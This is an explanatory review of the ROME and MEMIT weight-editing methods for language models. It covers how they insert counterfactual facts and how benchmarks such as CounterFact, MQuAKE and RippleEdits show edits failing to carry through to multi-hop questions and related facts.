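# Ripple Effects and Multi-Hop Failures in Edits Made with Kevin Meng's ROME and MEMIT

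## How ROME and MEMIT change a fact, and what their authors claimed

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) change facts in a large language model by rewriting a small part of its weights, the numbers learned in training, without retraining it. Kevin Meng of MIT and David Bau of Northeastern University developed both with Alex Andonian of MIT and Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion. Arnab Sen Sharma of Northeastern joined them for MEMIT. ROME dates from early 2022 and changes one fact at a time, while MEMIT followed in October 2022 and changes thousands at once.

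In the usual example, from *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) edited GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Given the prompt "You can get from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower by", the edited model continued with a train to Rome, although the edit had involved no sentence about trains or Berlin. But when prompted about the sights of Paris, a model edited in this way can still mention the Eiffel Tower. Later benchmarks measured the same kind of gap on a larger scale, using questions that require the edited fact as one of several steps and checking other facts that should change with it.

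A fact triple is a fact written as subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). A knowledge edit replaces the object, for example changing Paris to Rome. If the new object is false, as it is here, the edit is called a counterfactual edit. Counterfactual edits are useful in experiments because the model cannot have learned the new answer in training.

GPT-style models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a vector of numbers for each token, called its hidden state. The vectors pass through a series of layers. Each layer adds to a token's vector the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of an MLP, a feed-forward network that works on one token's vector at a time. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

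ROME and MEMIT change only the weights of MLP layers. Meng and his co-authors chose these layers using an experiment they call causal tracing. They corrupted the subject's name so that the model no longer produced the fact, then restored single hidden states from an uncorrupted run to see which ones brought back the right answer. States at the last token of the name did, and the MLP layers in the middle of the model contributed most to this effect. Later experiments tested whether causal tracing is also a good guide to where to edit.

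### One edit, step by step

An MLP layer has two weight matrices. The first expands the hidden state into a much longer vector, a nonlinear function acts on that vector, and the second, W, maps the result back to the original size. ROME changes only W.

Meng and colleagues treat W as a key-value memory, an idea they take from 1970s work on linear associative memories. The long vector that enters W is a key k, the vector that leaves it is a value v, and W stores many such pairs, with Wk ≈ v for each. On this view, the key encodes a subject and the value encodes what the model has memorised about it. Inserting a fact requires a new pair, k\* and v\*.

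ROME first computes the key, k\*. It runs the model on about fifty short random snippets of text, each followed by the subject's name, and records the vector that enters W at the name's last token ("Tower" in "Eiffel Tower"). The average of these vectors is k\*. ROME doesn't use the relation in this step, so k\* represents the Eiffel Tower, not its location.

The value takes an optimisation. ROME substitutes a trial vector z for the MLP layer's output at that same token and adjusts z by gradient descent to minimise

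L(z) = −log P_z(o\* | p) + λ · D_KL( P_z(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′) ).

Here P is the unedited model's prediction and P_z its prediction with z in place. The prompt p states the subject and relation, and o\* is the new object, so the first term falls as "Rome" becomes more probable after "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The second term penalises changes to the model's prediction after the prompt p′, "Eiffel Tower is a", and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This term is meant to keep the edit from changing what kind of thing the model takes the tower to be. The z with the lowest loss becomes v\*, which is found before any of the model's weights are changed.

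Last comes the update itself. ROME looks for the matrix Ŵ that disturbs the stored pairs as little as possible, measured by squared error, while returning exactly v\* for k\*. That problem has a closed solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.

C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in use. Nobody has a list of those, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the keys that Wikipedia text produces. Multiplying k\* by the inverse of C steers the change away from directions that ordinary keys use heavily. The superscript ᵀ turns the resulting column into a row. Λ is a column vector, fixed by the requirement that Ŵk\* = v\*:

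Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The numerator is the value the layer should return minus the value it returns now, and the denominator is a single number. The update is a column times a row, which gives a matrix of rank one (hence the name Rank-One Model Editing), so it shifts every row of W in the same direction, by different amounts.

For any other key k, the edit changes the layer's output by Λ times k\*ᵀC⁻¹k. This factor is close to zero for a key quite unlike k\*, so the model can still place the Louvre in Paris. But the edit also has little effect on a prompt such as "The most famous tower in Rome is", which contains no Eiffel Tower token from which the model could form k\*. The loss for v\* contains no fact besides the edited one. If the model answers the Berlin prompt correctly, it is because the prompt names the tower, the edited layer returns the new value, and later layers compute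 with it.

### From one fact to thousands

MEMIT keeps this view of the MLP layer and changes the bookkeeping. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, drop the demand that each new pair hold exactly. They minimise the squared error on old and new pairs together, which gives for a single layer the change

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

The columns of K₁ are the keys of all the new facts, and R is the old weights' error on those keys. C₀ plays the same role as C in ROME, but is multiplied by a constant (typically 15,000) that sets how heavily old memories are weighted relative to new ones. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, showed that ROME and MEMIT optimise the same objective.

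MEMIT also differs from ROME by dividing the edit among several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each fact, it first finds a target hidden state at layer 8 that makes the model output the new object. The change to layer 3 then covers a sixth of the distance to that target, the change to layer 4 covers a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 covers the rest. Because changing one layer alters the input to the next, MEMIT recomputes the vectors after each step.

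Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 true facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, into GPT-J. Afterwards the model's top prediction was right for 96.7% of them and for 89.7% when the prompts were reworded, while its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 ROME edits in sequence, the model was right on 21.0% of the inserted facts and 0.9% of the unrelated ones.

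### What the scores count

To test counterfactual edits, the group built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records, each with one false fact to insert and several sets of prompts. Of its three main scores, efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one on the edit's own prompt. The paraphrase score makes the same comparison on rewordings, such as "To visit the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to". The neighbourhood score measures specificity, or how well an edit leaves other facts unchanged, by counting how often the model still gives the old object the higher probability for other subjects that share it, such as the Louvre.

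| GPT-J on CounterFact | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND (a trained network proposes the weight change) | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME, preprint | 99.6 | 93.6 | 79.4 |
| ROME, published version | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

All rows but the last come from the preprint, where Meng and colleagues used 2,000 records for GPT-J. Each rival method does poorly on at least one score. When an edit relocates the Eiffel Tower, plain fine-tuning also changes where the model places the Louvre, and edits made by constrained fine-tuning often don't hold when the prompt is reworded. ROME does well on all three scores, so by these measures the claim to have beaten earlier methods is sound.

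This criterion is lenient, though, because an edit counts as a success if the model gives Rome a higher probability than Paris, even if Rome is not the model's answer. The preprint also gives the average margin between the two probabilities. For ROME on GPT-J, it drops from 95.9 percentage points on the prompt used for the edit to 41.7 on paraphrases.

None of the three scores tests a chain of facts. CounterFact's generation prompts come closest, such as "Where can I eat lunch near the Eiffel Tower". Meng and colleagues chose these prompts because an answer has to combine the new location with other knowledge, but the example still names the edited subject, the tower. They scored the output by how closely its vocabulary matched that of reference texts about things that really have the new attribute. ROME raised that similarity on GPT-J from 29.8 to 41.6. A text full of Roman place names would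 score well even if the restaurant in it did not exist.

### "Knowledge" and "associations"

In the preprint, Meng and colleagues distinguish saying a sentence by rote from knowing a fact, which they describe as staying consistent when the wording changes. They hypothesised that knowing takes place in the MLP layers at the subject's last token, and saying in attention near the end of the prompt. To test this, they inserted 350 counterfactuals twice, once with ROME and once by fine-tuning attention weights. Both methods could make the model recite the new statement, though the attention edits did so less reliably, and both left facts about other subjects unchanged. On paraphrases, the attention edits almost always failed, while ROME usually raised the probability of the new object.

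That is good evidence of a difference between two kinds of edit. It is weaker evidence about knowledge, because the preprint's measurements don't fully cover its definition of a good edit. Under that definition, a good edit also "modifies related facts to ensure consistency", which the preprint labels "generalization", but the generalization score covers paraphrases. Related facts come in mainly through the generation prompts and through samples such as the Berlin journey. Meng and his co-authors wrote that this text "strikingly reflects knowledge of the edited fact", though in it the traveller reaches Rome in under six hours, far too fast for any real train.

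When the paper appeared at NeurIPS later in 2022, "Factual Knowledge" in its title had become "Factual Associations". On the project page for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues still write about knowledge. They say that knowing differs from saying, and that someone who learns the tower has moved should also know that visiting it requires travel to Rome. In the MEMIT paper, generalization means that the model still gives the new fact when the question is rephrased.

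Meng and colleagues are also more open about ROME's limits in the published version. They state that its edits run in one direction only, so a fact and its converse need two separate edits. They present ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to keep a model up to date. They also repeat the preprint's warning that even after a successful edit, the model will produce plausible new facts that have no basis in evidence and are probably false. This complicates any test of an edit's consequences, since an edited model that names a lunch spot near the tower in Rome may be drawing on the edit and inventing the rest.

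Outside criticism began in the same year, with informal tests by a researcher who worked mostly on GPT-2. Edits held when the prompt named the subject but tended to fail when it didn't. After an edit that made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the model still answered French when the prompt identified her by one of her films. An absurd edit to what cheese comes from had no effect on "fromage" but sometimes carried over to cheddar, feta or gouda, depending largely on the wording of the prompt. These are a few examples rather than a benchmark, but they fit the update formula. Under that formula, an edit also affects any keys that resemble k\*, and similarity between vectors need not reflect a connection in meaning or logic.

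When Bau (2026) taught the ROME paper to a class in February, a student asked whether editing one fact disturbs related ones. He answered that it must, because a matrix that stores more facts than it has dimensions stores them approximately, and they interfere. He considers it an open question whether the interference is predictable. For example, moving the Space Needle from Seattle to Rome might also move a Seattle stadium to another Italian city. He had seen a little anecdotal evidence of this, along with changes that looked random. Such interference is different from the logical consequences of an edit. Moving the Space Needle to Rome implies that it is now in Italy, but not that a stadium should move too.

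In the same class, Bau said the paraphrase test does little more than reword the original question. He said support was growing for the idea that MLP layers store a model's facts, but that it was not fully proven. He also said the matrix can return the trumpet when given the key for Miles Davis, but he knew of no practical way to extract a list of the musicians it covers.

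## MQuAKE: questions that need the edited fact as one step

In *MQuAKE*, Zexuan Zhong, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2023) went beyond paraphrases and asked edited models questions whose answers follow from the new fact. For example, if an edit makes Rishi Sunak the UK prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" should change too. This is a multi-hop question because answering it takes a chain of two or more facts, each called a hop. Sunak, who links the two hops but isn't named in the question, is called the bridge entity.

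### Building the questions

The chains come from Wikidata, a public database of fact triples. Zexuan Zhong's group selected 37 common relations and the most common 20% of entities, and drew chains of two to four facts from them. They kept a chain only if GPT-J could recall each of its facts on its own, so the unedited model's mistakes on the full question don't come from missing facts. ChatGPT then wrote three differently worded questions for each chain.

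MQuAKE-CF, the counterfactual set, has 9,218 instances, each with a chain, its questions and one to four false facts to insert. Most papers use a sample of 3,000, which originally had 1,000 chains of each length. MQuAKE-T uses facts that really changed between 2021 and 2023. It has 1,868 instances with one edit each, and about three quarters of its chains have two hops.

In one counterfactual instance, the question is which city the employer of WALL-E's creator is headquartered in. Its two edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing.

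| Hop | Before the edits | After the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Creator of WALL-E | Andrew Stanton | James Watt (edited) |
| Employer of the creator | Pixar | University of Glasgow (not edited) |
| Headquarters of the employer | Emeryville | Beijing (edited) |

The model has to supply the middle fact, which is true, from what it already knows. The answer is Glasgow if only the edit to WALL-E takes effect, and it stays Emeryville if only the edit to the university does.

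Zexuan Zhong and colleagues report three scores. Edit-wise success is the share of edits for which the model gives the new object when asked for that fact alone. Instance-wise accuracy is the share of instances in which the model recalls every fact in the new chain when asked for each one separately. Multi-hop accuracy is the share of instances in which it answers the full question correctly. This last score is generous because a correct answer to any one of the three phrasings counts as a success.

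### Results, and the claim of "hard coding"

The group revised its results in September 2024, after other researchers had found errors in the dataset. In the revision, unedited GPT-J answers 40.5% of the multi-hop questions correctly. After ROME edits, it recalls 88.3% of the edited facts but answers 7.4% of the questions correctly. After MEMIT edits, it recalls 96.2% and answers 7.0% correctly. The original figures were similar, at 43.4% before editing and 7.6% after ROME.

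Chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out intermediate steps before its answer, raises ROME's score to 19.9% and MEMIT's to 11.8%. On the real changes, both fall to 0.3% without it.

Zexuan Zhong and colleagues infer that these methods are "hard coding" facts, so that the model gives the new answer when asked for it but doesn't connect that answer with the rest of its stored knowledge.

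Before any edit, GPT-J missed 59.5% of the questions even though it could recall every fact in the original chains, so editing does not cause all of the failure. ROME's 7.4% should therefore be compared with the unedited model's 40.5%, not with the 88.3% of edits that the model recalls after editing. Failed edits explain only a little of the remaining gap. With about two edits per chain in the corrected set, ROME should score about 32% and MEMIT about 37% if the edited model chained facts as well as the unedited one and its failures to recall edits were independent of each other.

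But 40.5% may be too high a standard. A model can sometimes answer a multi-hop question correctly without using the bridge entity. For instance, WALL-E and Emeryville may well appear together in articles about Pixar, so a model trained on those articles could associate the two directly. It has had no such chance to associate WALL-E with Beijing, because a counterfactual edit supplies one false fact and none of the surrounding text that would exist if the fact were true.

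Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test that tries to exclude such shortcuts. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose starting entity and answer never appeared together in any of them. They tested 41 models, required them to answer without writing down the bridge entity, and counted only questions whose separate facts the model knew. The best models answered about 80% correctly when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. The paper also found that 85% of the questions in one earlier dataset (not MQuAKE) were open to shortcuts.

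So even facts learned in ordinary training can fail to combine about as often as ROME's edits do, depending on what links them. Yang and colleagues used two-hop questions and mostly much newer models, so their percentages don't carry over to GPT-J. MQuAKE has no matching control, such as a set of unedited chains whose two ends never appear together in the training text. Without one, we can't use the drop from 40.5% to 7% to tell how much of the problem is specific to edits.

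Shortcuts may also keep an old answer in place after an edit. Yang and colleagues cite Ju and co-authors, who linked this kind of co-occurrence to failures in multi-hop editing. This may be one reason GPT-J does so badly on the real changes, even though most of those chains are short.

The chain-of-thought scores are better evidence for hard coding, because a model that writes down the bridge entity no longer has to combine the facts internally. After MEMIT, GPT-J recalls 96.2% of the edits but answers only 11.8% of the full questions correctly when it writes out its steps. GPT-J's weakness may explain some of these failures, since Yang and colleagues found that larger models are better at combining facts when they write out the steps.

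Weight edits are not much more usable in newer models of a similar size. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EchoEdit*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on the corrected counterfactual set and measured 7.1% for MEMIT. AlphaEdit, a later method that also rewrites MLP weights but restricts the change to protect existing facts, reached 7.4%.

Another obstacle is that ROME's key depends on the subject's name, and the WALL-E question never mentions the University of Glasgow. So it matters whether the edited fact comes first or second in a chain, and *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) treats the two cases separately.

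### Keeping the edits outside the model

Zexuan Zhong and colleagues also proposed MeLLo, a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores each edit as a sentence in an external memory. The language model breaks the question into sub-questions and gives a tentative answer to each. A separate retrieval model then finds the stored edit closest to the sub-question, and the language model checks whether that edit contradicts its answer. If it does, the language model uses the answer from the edit and continues to the next sub-question.

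For the WALL-E question, the model would first answer Andrew Stanton, then retrieve the edit about James Watt and switch to Watt. It would then name the University of Glasgow as Watt's employer and keep that answer, because no stored edit contradicts it. Next it would answer Glasgow, then switch to Beijing because of another stored edit.

In the original results with Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, MeLLo correctly answered 20.3% of the counterfactual questions when its memory held one instance's edits at a time, and 10.2% when it held the edits from all 3,000 instances. On questions about real changes, its accuracy fell from 84.4% with one instance's edits to 51.3% with the edits from all 1,868.

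MeLLo's results depend heavily on the model that runs it. Shi and colleagues measured 11.6% with Llama-3.1-8B and 1.9% with Qwen2.5-7B on the corrected set. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA*, ran it with the much larger DeepSeek-V3 and measured 80.9% on two-hop questions but 9.3% on four-hop ones.

### Conflicts between instances

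A larger memory makes it easier to retrieve the wrong edit, but part of MeLLo's drop comes from the dataset. An edit for one instance can contradict a fact that another instance depends on. For example, one edit changes the official language of Helsinki to Black Speech, a language invented by Tolkien, but the expected answer to another question depends on Helsinki's language being Finnish. A method that stores both instances' edits and applies them correctly will get that question wrong.

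In *DeepEdit*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found these conflicts and removed the affected instances, leaving a set they called MQuAKE-2002. Shaochen Zhong, Yifan Lu and colleagues (2025) then audited the whole benchmark in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*. They found that when all 3,000 instances are edited, 998 have a chain that another instance's edit contradicts. In a few cases, the edits directly contradict each other. For example, one makes Nintendo the manufacturer of the Ford Mustang, while others make Fiat the manufacturer.

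The audit also found 672 instances in which all three questions omit part of the chain. One chain goes from Albert Mohler to his employer and then to the employer's religion, but the questions ask only about Mohler's religion. Editing his employer should not change the answer to those questions, but the dataset's labeled answer does change.

Zexuan Zhong and Wu confirmed the findings, and the MQuAKE team released a corrected sample, MQuAKE-CF-3k-v2. It resolves the conflicts between edited instances but, by the audit's count, still has 633 incomplete questions. In MQuAKE-Remastered, Shaochen Zhong and colleagues used Llama 3.1 405B to rewrite the questions and hid any stored edit that contradicted the chain under test. They also compiled a conflict-free set of 6,334 instances for methods like ROME, whose edits are in the weights and cannot be hidden this way.

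These corrections make a large difference to memory-based methods. Shaochen Zhong's group tested its own method, GWalk, which stores edits as a graph of triples and looks up each hop by its subject and relation. With Llama-3.1-8B and all 3,000 instances edited, GWalk scored 39.6% on the original data. Fixing the conflicts between edited instances, with no other major correction, raised its score to 71.4%.

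These errors affect the main ROME and MEMIT results much less. The MQuAKE team applied and tested each instance's edits separately, so edits from different instances could not conflict. Even if every incomplete question in the corrected sample counted as a failure, a method that answered all the others correctly would score about 79%.

Shaochen Zhong and colleagues also criticise the usual practice of testing only on edited instances. Existing methods often retrieve an irrelevant edit when a sub-question concerns a fact that hasn't changed, and such tests can miss many of these errors. Their benchmark therefore includes unedited questions, which are far more common in real use.

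### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Later scores are hard to compare because papers use different versions of the data. *HyperPatch* (2026) uses the MQuAKE team's corrected sample, while *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses MQuAKE-Remastered. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025) uses MQuAKE-2002 because of the conflicts in the original 3,000. Shi and colleagues at least compare several methods on the same model and questions:

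| Llama-3.1-8B | Where the edits are | Corrected counterfactual set | Real changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Weights | 7.1 | 45.3 |
| AlphaEdit | Weights | 7.4 | 43.6 |
| MeLLo | External memory | 11.6 | 58.9 |
| RAE (retrieves facts from a knowledge graph) | Outside the weights | 53.5 | 52.2 |
| DecKER (plans the reasoning before adding the new facts) | Prompt | 58.2 | 81.7 |
| EchoEdit | Outside the weights | 68.6 | 89.4 |

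EchoEdit builds a small graph of facts around each edit, removes the facts that the edit makes obsolete, and answers sub-questions from the graph. Without the graph, its score on the counterfactual set falls from 68.6% to 32.8%. The graph draws on Wikidata, which is also the source of MQuAKE's questions, and this overlap may give EchoEdit an advantage. Shaochen Zhong and colleagues raised the same concern about RAE, but said the advantage remains to be confirmed.

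On the real changes in MQuAKE-T, MEMIT scored 45.3% with Llama 3.1, compared with 0.3% with GPT-J. But Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, after these facts had changed, so it may have learned many of the new answers in training rather than from the edits. This makes MQuAKE-T a poor test of editing for recent models.

Wu and colleagues report a still higher figure for Reason-KE, which trains a model to reason from edits given in its prompt. With Qwen2.5-7B, it averages 90.2% on the 3,000 counterfactual instances across prompts with and without irrelevant edits. ROME on the same model scores about 12% on two-hop questions and between 5% and 6% on four-hop questions.

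The 90.2% is probably inflated. Wu and colleagues built their training data from the full MQuAKE-CF set of 9,218 instances, and Shaochen Zhong's audit describes the 3,000 test instances as a subset of that set. If the audit is right, the model trained on its own test questions, though Wu and colleagues state that the two sets don't overlap. *Reason-KE++* (2025), a successor, uses the same sets and makes the same claim.

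Wu and colleagues identified another weakness in this kind of test. In 1,852 of the 3,000 instances, the final answer is the new object of one of the edits, as Beijing is in the WALL-E example, so a model that sees the edits can often pick out the answer without following the chain. A version they trained to give only the answer, with no reasoning, scored 92.0% when the prompt contained just the relevant edits and 38.4% when it also contained the largest number of irrelevant edits.

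Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) report a similar figure in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, but for a different measure, which they call neighbourhood success. Their method, CoT2Edit, scores 92.0% on it with Llama3-8B, but ROME scores 60.4%, far above its usual multi-hop accuracy. They also used 2,000 MQuAKE entries to build their training data.

Some recent models need no special method if the new facts are in the prompt. In *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), Qwen3-32B correctly answers 81.8% of multi-hop questions about the updated facts this way. A weight edit can still help when added to external text notes. In *TASK Memory* (2026), it raised multi-hop accuracy from 69.0% to 76.8% and lowered the share of cases where the system returned the old answer from 6.5% to 3.0%.

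Training can also store new facts in the weights in a form the model can use in further reasoning. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), a Qwen3 model trained on background stories and multi-hop questions scores 83.0% on MQuAKE-CF's portability test, which checks whether the model can apply an edit to other questions. With the correct edits in its prompt instead, Qwen3 scores 93.5%. This training uses far more data than the single triple that ROME inserts, including multi-hop questions.

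## RippleEdits: what else should change when one fact changes

MQuAKE tests one kind of consequence, the answer at the end of a chain of facts. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests a wider range, including facts that an edit should leave unchanged. It represents a model's knowledge as a set K of fact triples. The ripple effect of an edit δ, written R(δ), is the set of triples that the model must then add, change or delete for K to match the world after the edit. The size of that set, |R(δ)|, is the edit's severity.

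Moving Rome from Italy to France would be a severe edit, since it changes the country of the Colosseum, the language spoken in Rome and much else. Giving the musician Prince a new sibling changes far less. Edits to well-known subjects are usually more severe, because more facts depend on them. Because the set of ripple effects, R(δ), can be very large, RippleEdits tests only facts within two hops of the edited subject or object.

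### One edit, six tests

The paper's main example adds Nicholas Carminowe, a member of parliament, to Prince's siblings. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, wrote out questions and answers for it, which in shortened form are:

| Test | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who are Nicholas Carminowe's siblings? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Member of parliament |
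| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Preservation | Who are Prince's other siblings? | Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Mattie Shaw |

Logical generalization applies a rule about the relation. Being a sibling is symmetric, so if Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Carminowe's sibling. The two compositionality tests use two-hop questions like MQuAKE's. The edited fact is the first hop in Compositionality I and the second in Compositionality II, where the model has to know that Prince founded Paisley Park Records. Subject aliasing uses another name for the same person. In the last two tests the answer should stay the same, because the edit shouldn't change who Prince's other siblings and mother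 are.

Some of these questions are easier than they look because the sentence stating the edit already contains a correct answer. Liu and colleagues found this was true of every Compositionality II and aliasing question in their test sample and 55.2% of the logical generalization questions, but only 11.7% of the Compositionality I questions. An edited model that gave Carminowe's name in reply to anything about Prince would pass the aliasing test without any reasoning. Compositionality I is a better test of whether the model can infer another fact from the new one.

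### The edits and the filter

RippleEdits has three groups of edits. The 2,000 recent edits are facts that changed in Wikidata in a 250-day period after July 2022. Cohen and colleagues assumed these facts were too new for the models to know, though a triple that is new to Wikidata may describe something old. The 1,000 random and 1,000 popular edits are counterfactual and replace the object with another of the same type, for example making London the capital of France. Subjects in the popular group come from Wikipedia's most viewed pages. The groups total 4,000 edits, but the figure in the paper's abstract is 5K. Liu and colleagues divided the released data into sets that total 4,686, so 5K may be a rounded count of a larger release.

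Edits have about 19 to 27 questions each on average, depending on the group. Cohen and colleagues generated the questions from Wikidata with handwritten templates and logical rules for 54 relations.

Before scoring a model, the RippleEdits evaluation excludes failed edits, where the model doesn't give the new object when asked for it directly. It also excludes questions that depend on facts the model couldn't recall before the edit. For example, if an edit gives someone a new mother, the model is asked about the person's new siblings only if it could already name that woman's children.

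Because of this filter, a wrong answer can't be due to a failed edit, as some wrong answers in MQuAKE can, and it is unlikely to be due to a gap in the model's knowledge. Either the model failed to combine the new fact with something it knew, or the edit damaged a fact it should have left unchanged.

The filter also removes many questions. With GPT-J, about a third remain in the recent and random groups and three quarters in the popular group. As Liu and colleagues point out, each model is also left with a different set of questions, so small differences in scores between models or methods mean little.

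### Results

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, along with in-context editing, which leaves the weights alone and states the new fact in the prompt. Their prompt begins with "Imagine that", because a counterfactual can contradict what the model has learned. An answer is correct if any name of the target appears in the first 20 tokens the model generates. These are their scores, averaged over the three groups of edits:

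| Test | ROME, GPT-2 XL | MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | ROME, LLaMA-7B | In-context, LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 26.5 | 29.0 | 31.0 | 62.6 |
| Compositionality I | 37.9 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 77.9 |
| Compositionality II | 37.7 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 77.6 |
| Subject aliasing | 93.9 | 97.6 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Preservation | 70.0 | 73.3 | 71.8 | 99.8 |
| Relation specificity | 37.6 | 39.1 | 39.6 | 75.2 |

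Aliasing accuracy is at least 86.8% for every model, method and group, which is consistent with the good paraphrase scores in the ROME paper. Accuracy is much lower on questions that require reasoning from the new fact, and also on relation specificity, which only requires the model to keep an old fact. After a ROME edit to one fact about a subject, GPT-2 XL wrongly answers most questions about the subject's other facts, which the edit should have left unchanged. CounterFact's neighbourhood score doesn't reflect this damage because it is based on other subjects.

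The averages combine groups with very different scores. On GPT-J, ROME scores 53.8% on logical generalization for random edits but 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because edits to them are more severe. That is plausible, but the filter also removes far more questions from the random group, so the two scores may come from questions of different difficulty. Preservation shows the opposite pattern. ROME on LLaMA scores 100% for popular edits and 17.8% for random ones, though there is only about one preservation question for every two edits.

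An editing method that does better on one kind of consequence can do worse on another. With GPT-2 XL, MEND scores 39.1% on logical generalization, which is better than ROME, but 17.0% and 13.6% on the two compositionality tests, which is much worse than ROME.

Larger models do better overall, but most of the improvement is between the two largest. ROME's average over all tests and groups is 50.6% on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), 51.6% on GPT-J (6 billion), 53.0% on LLaMA (7 billion) and 63.1% on GPT-NeoX (20 billion). The models come from different families and were tested on different surviving questions, so size may not fully explain the gains. In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) found little benefit from size on logical generalization, where MEMIT scored 18.6% with Llama-3-8B and 22.1% with the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B.

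Newer methods that edit only the requested fact haven't solved the problem either. On 100 popular edits, *SUIT* (2025) reports logical generalization scores of 18.8% for MEMIT, 21.0% for AlphaEdit and 25.7% for its own method.

In-context editing beats ROME by 29 points on LLaMA, averaged over all six tests, and by about 12 on GPT-NeoX. So LLaMA can draw many of these conclusions when the new fact is in the prompt, and poor reasoning doesn't fully explain its failures after a ROME edit. The advantage is smaller in a weaker model. Liu and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B on questions whose answers don't appear in the edit, without filtering out facts the model didn't know. It answered 9.2% correctly before editing, 12.7% after MEMIT and 22.4% with the fact in the prompt. Their method, PropMEND, which trains a separate network to make weight changes that carry over to such questions, also reached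 22.4%.

### Wrong answers, but seldom the old ones

Cohen and colleagues conclude that these edits mostly work at a surface level and don't spread to related facts, but their error analysis complicates this. They sampled 200 failures for ROME and in-context editing on each of three models, and sorted them by what the edited model said. After ROME edits, the models gave the old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of failures. In another 31% to 45% they were evasive, with replies such as "unknown" or "a mystery", and in the rest they named a wrong object or produced unrelated text. In every setting, at least 68% of failures gave something other than the old answer, with the lowest share for in-context editing on GPT-2 XL.

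An edit often changes the answers to related questions without making them correct. If it changed only the reply to one question, most of those answers should stay the same. The term "surface-level" is therefore fair in that few related facts update correctly, but misleading because the edit's effects extend beyond that one reply.

But the 68% probably overstates the disturbance. The paper doesn't say that the sample excluded the preservation and relation specificity tests, where the old answer is still correct and any failure is therefore a changed answer. A breakdown by test would show how often the old answer stays the same when it should change.

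### Which related facts change

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a property of the unedited model that predicts where an edit will spread. They used the gradient of an answer's probability, which shows how a small change to each weight would raise or lower that probability. If two facts have similar gradients, a weight change that affects one should affect the other. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine similarity between the two:

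GradSim(x, y) = cos( ∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y) ).

Here x is the fact to be edited and y is a related fact. Each has a question q and an answer a, and the gradients are taken with respect to the model's weights. For example, x could be Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship and y the language he speaks. If an edit changes his citizenship to Syrian, the benchmark's correct answer for his language becomes Arabic.

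Across ROME and MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B, GradSim correlated with success on the four tests where something should change, with a coefficient as high as 0.85. It also helps explain some errors. After the DiCaprio edit, the models completed "Leonardo is not a citizen of" with "Syria" because the statement and its negation have very similar gradients, so the edit raised the probability of "Syria" after both. The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked about his language, and the gradient for that wrong answer was closer to the edited fact's than the gradient for "Arabic" was. When Qin and colleagues edited a bilingual model in one language and questioned it in the other, gradient similarity was near zero and the edit rarely transferred.

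On this account, an edit spreads to facts that depend on the weights in a similar way, whether or not those facts follow from the edit. That agrees with the ROME formula, in which an edit affects other keys to the extent that they resemble the edited one. But Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and they found no correlation on the two tests where facts should stay the same.

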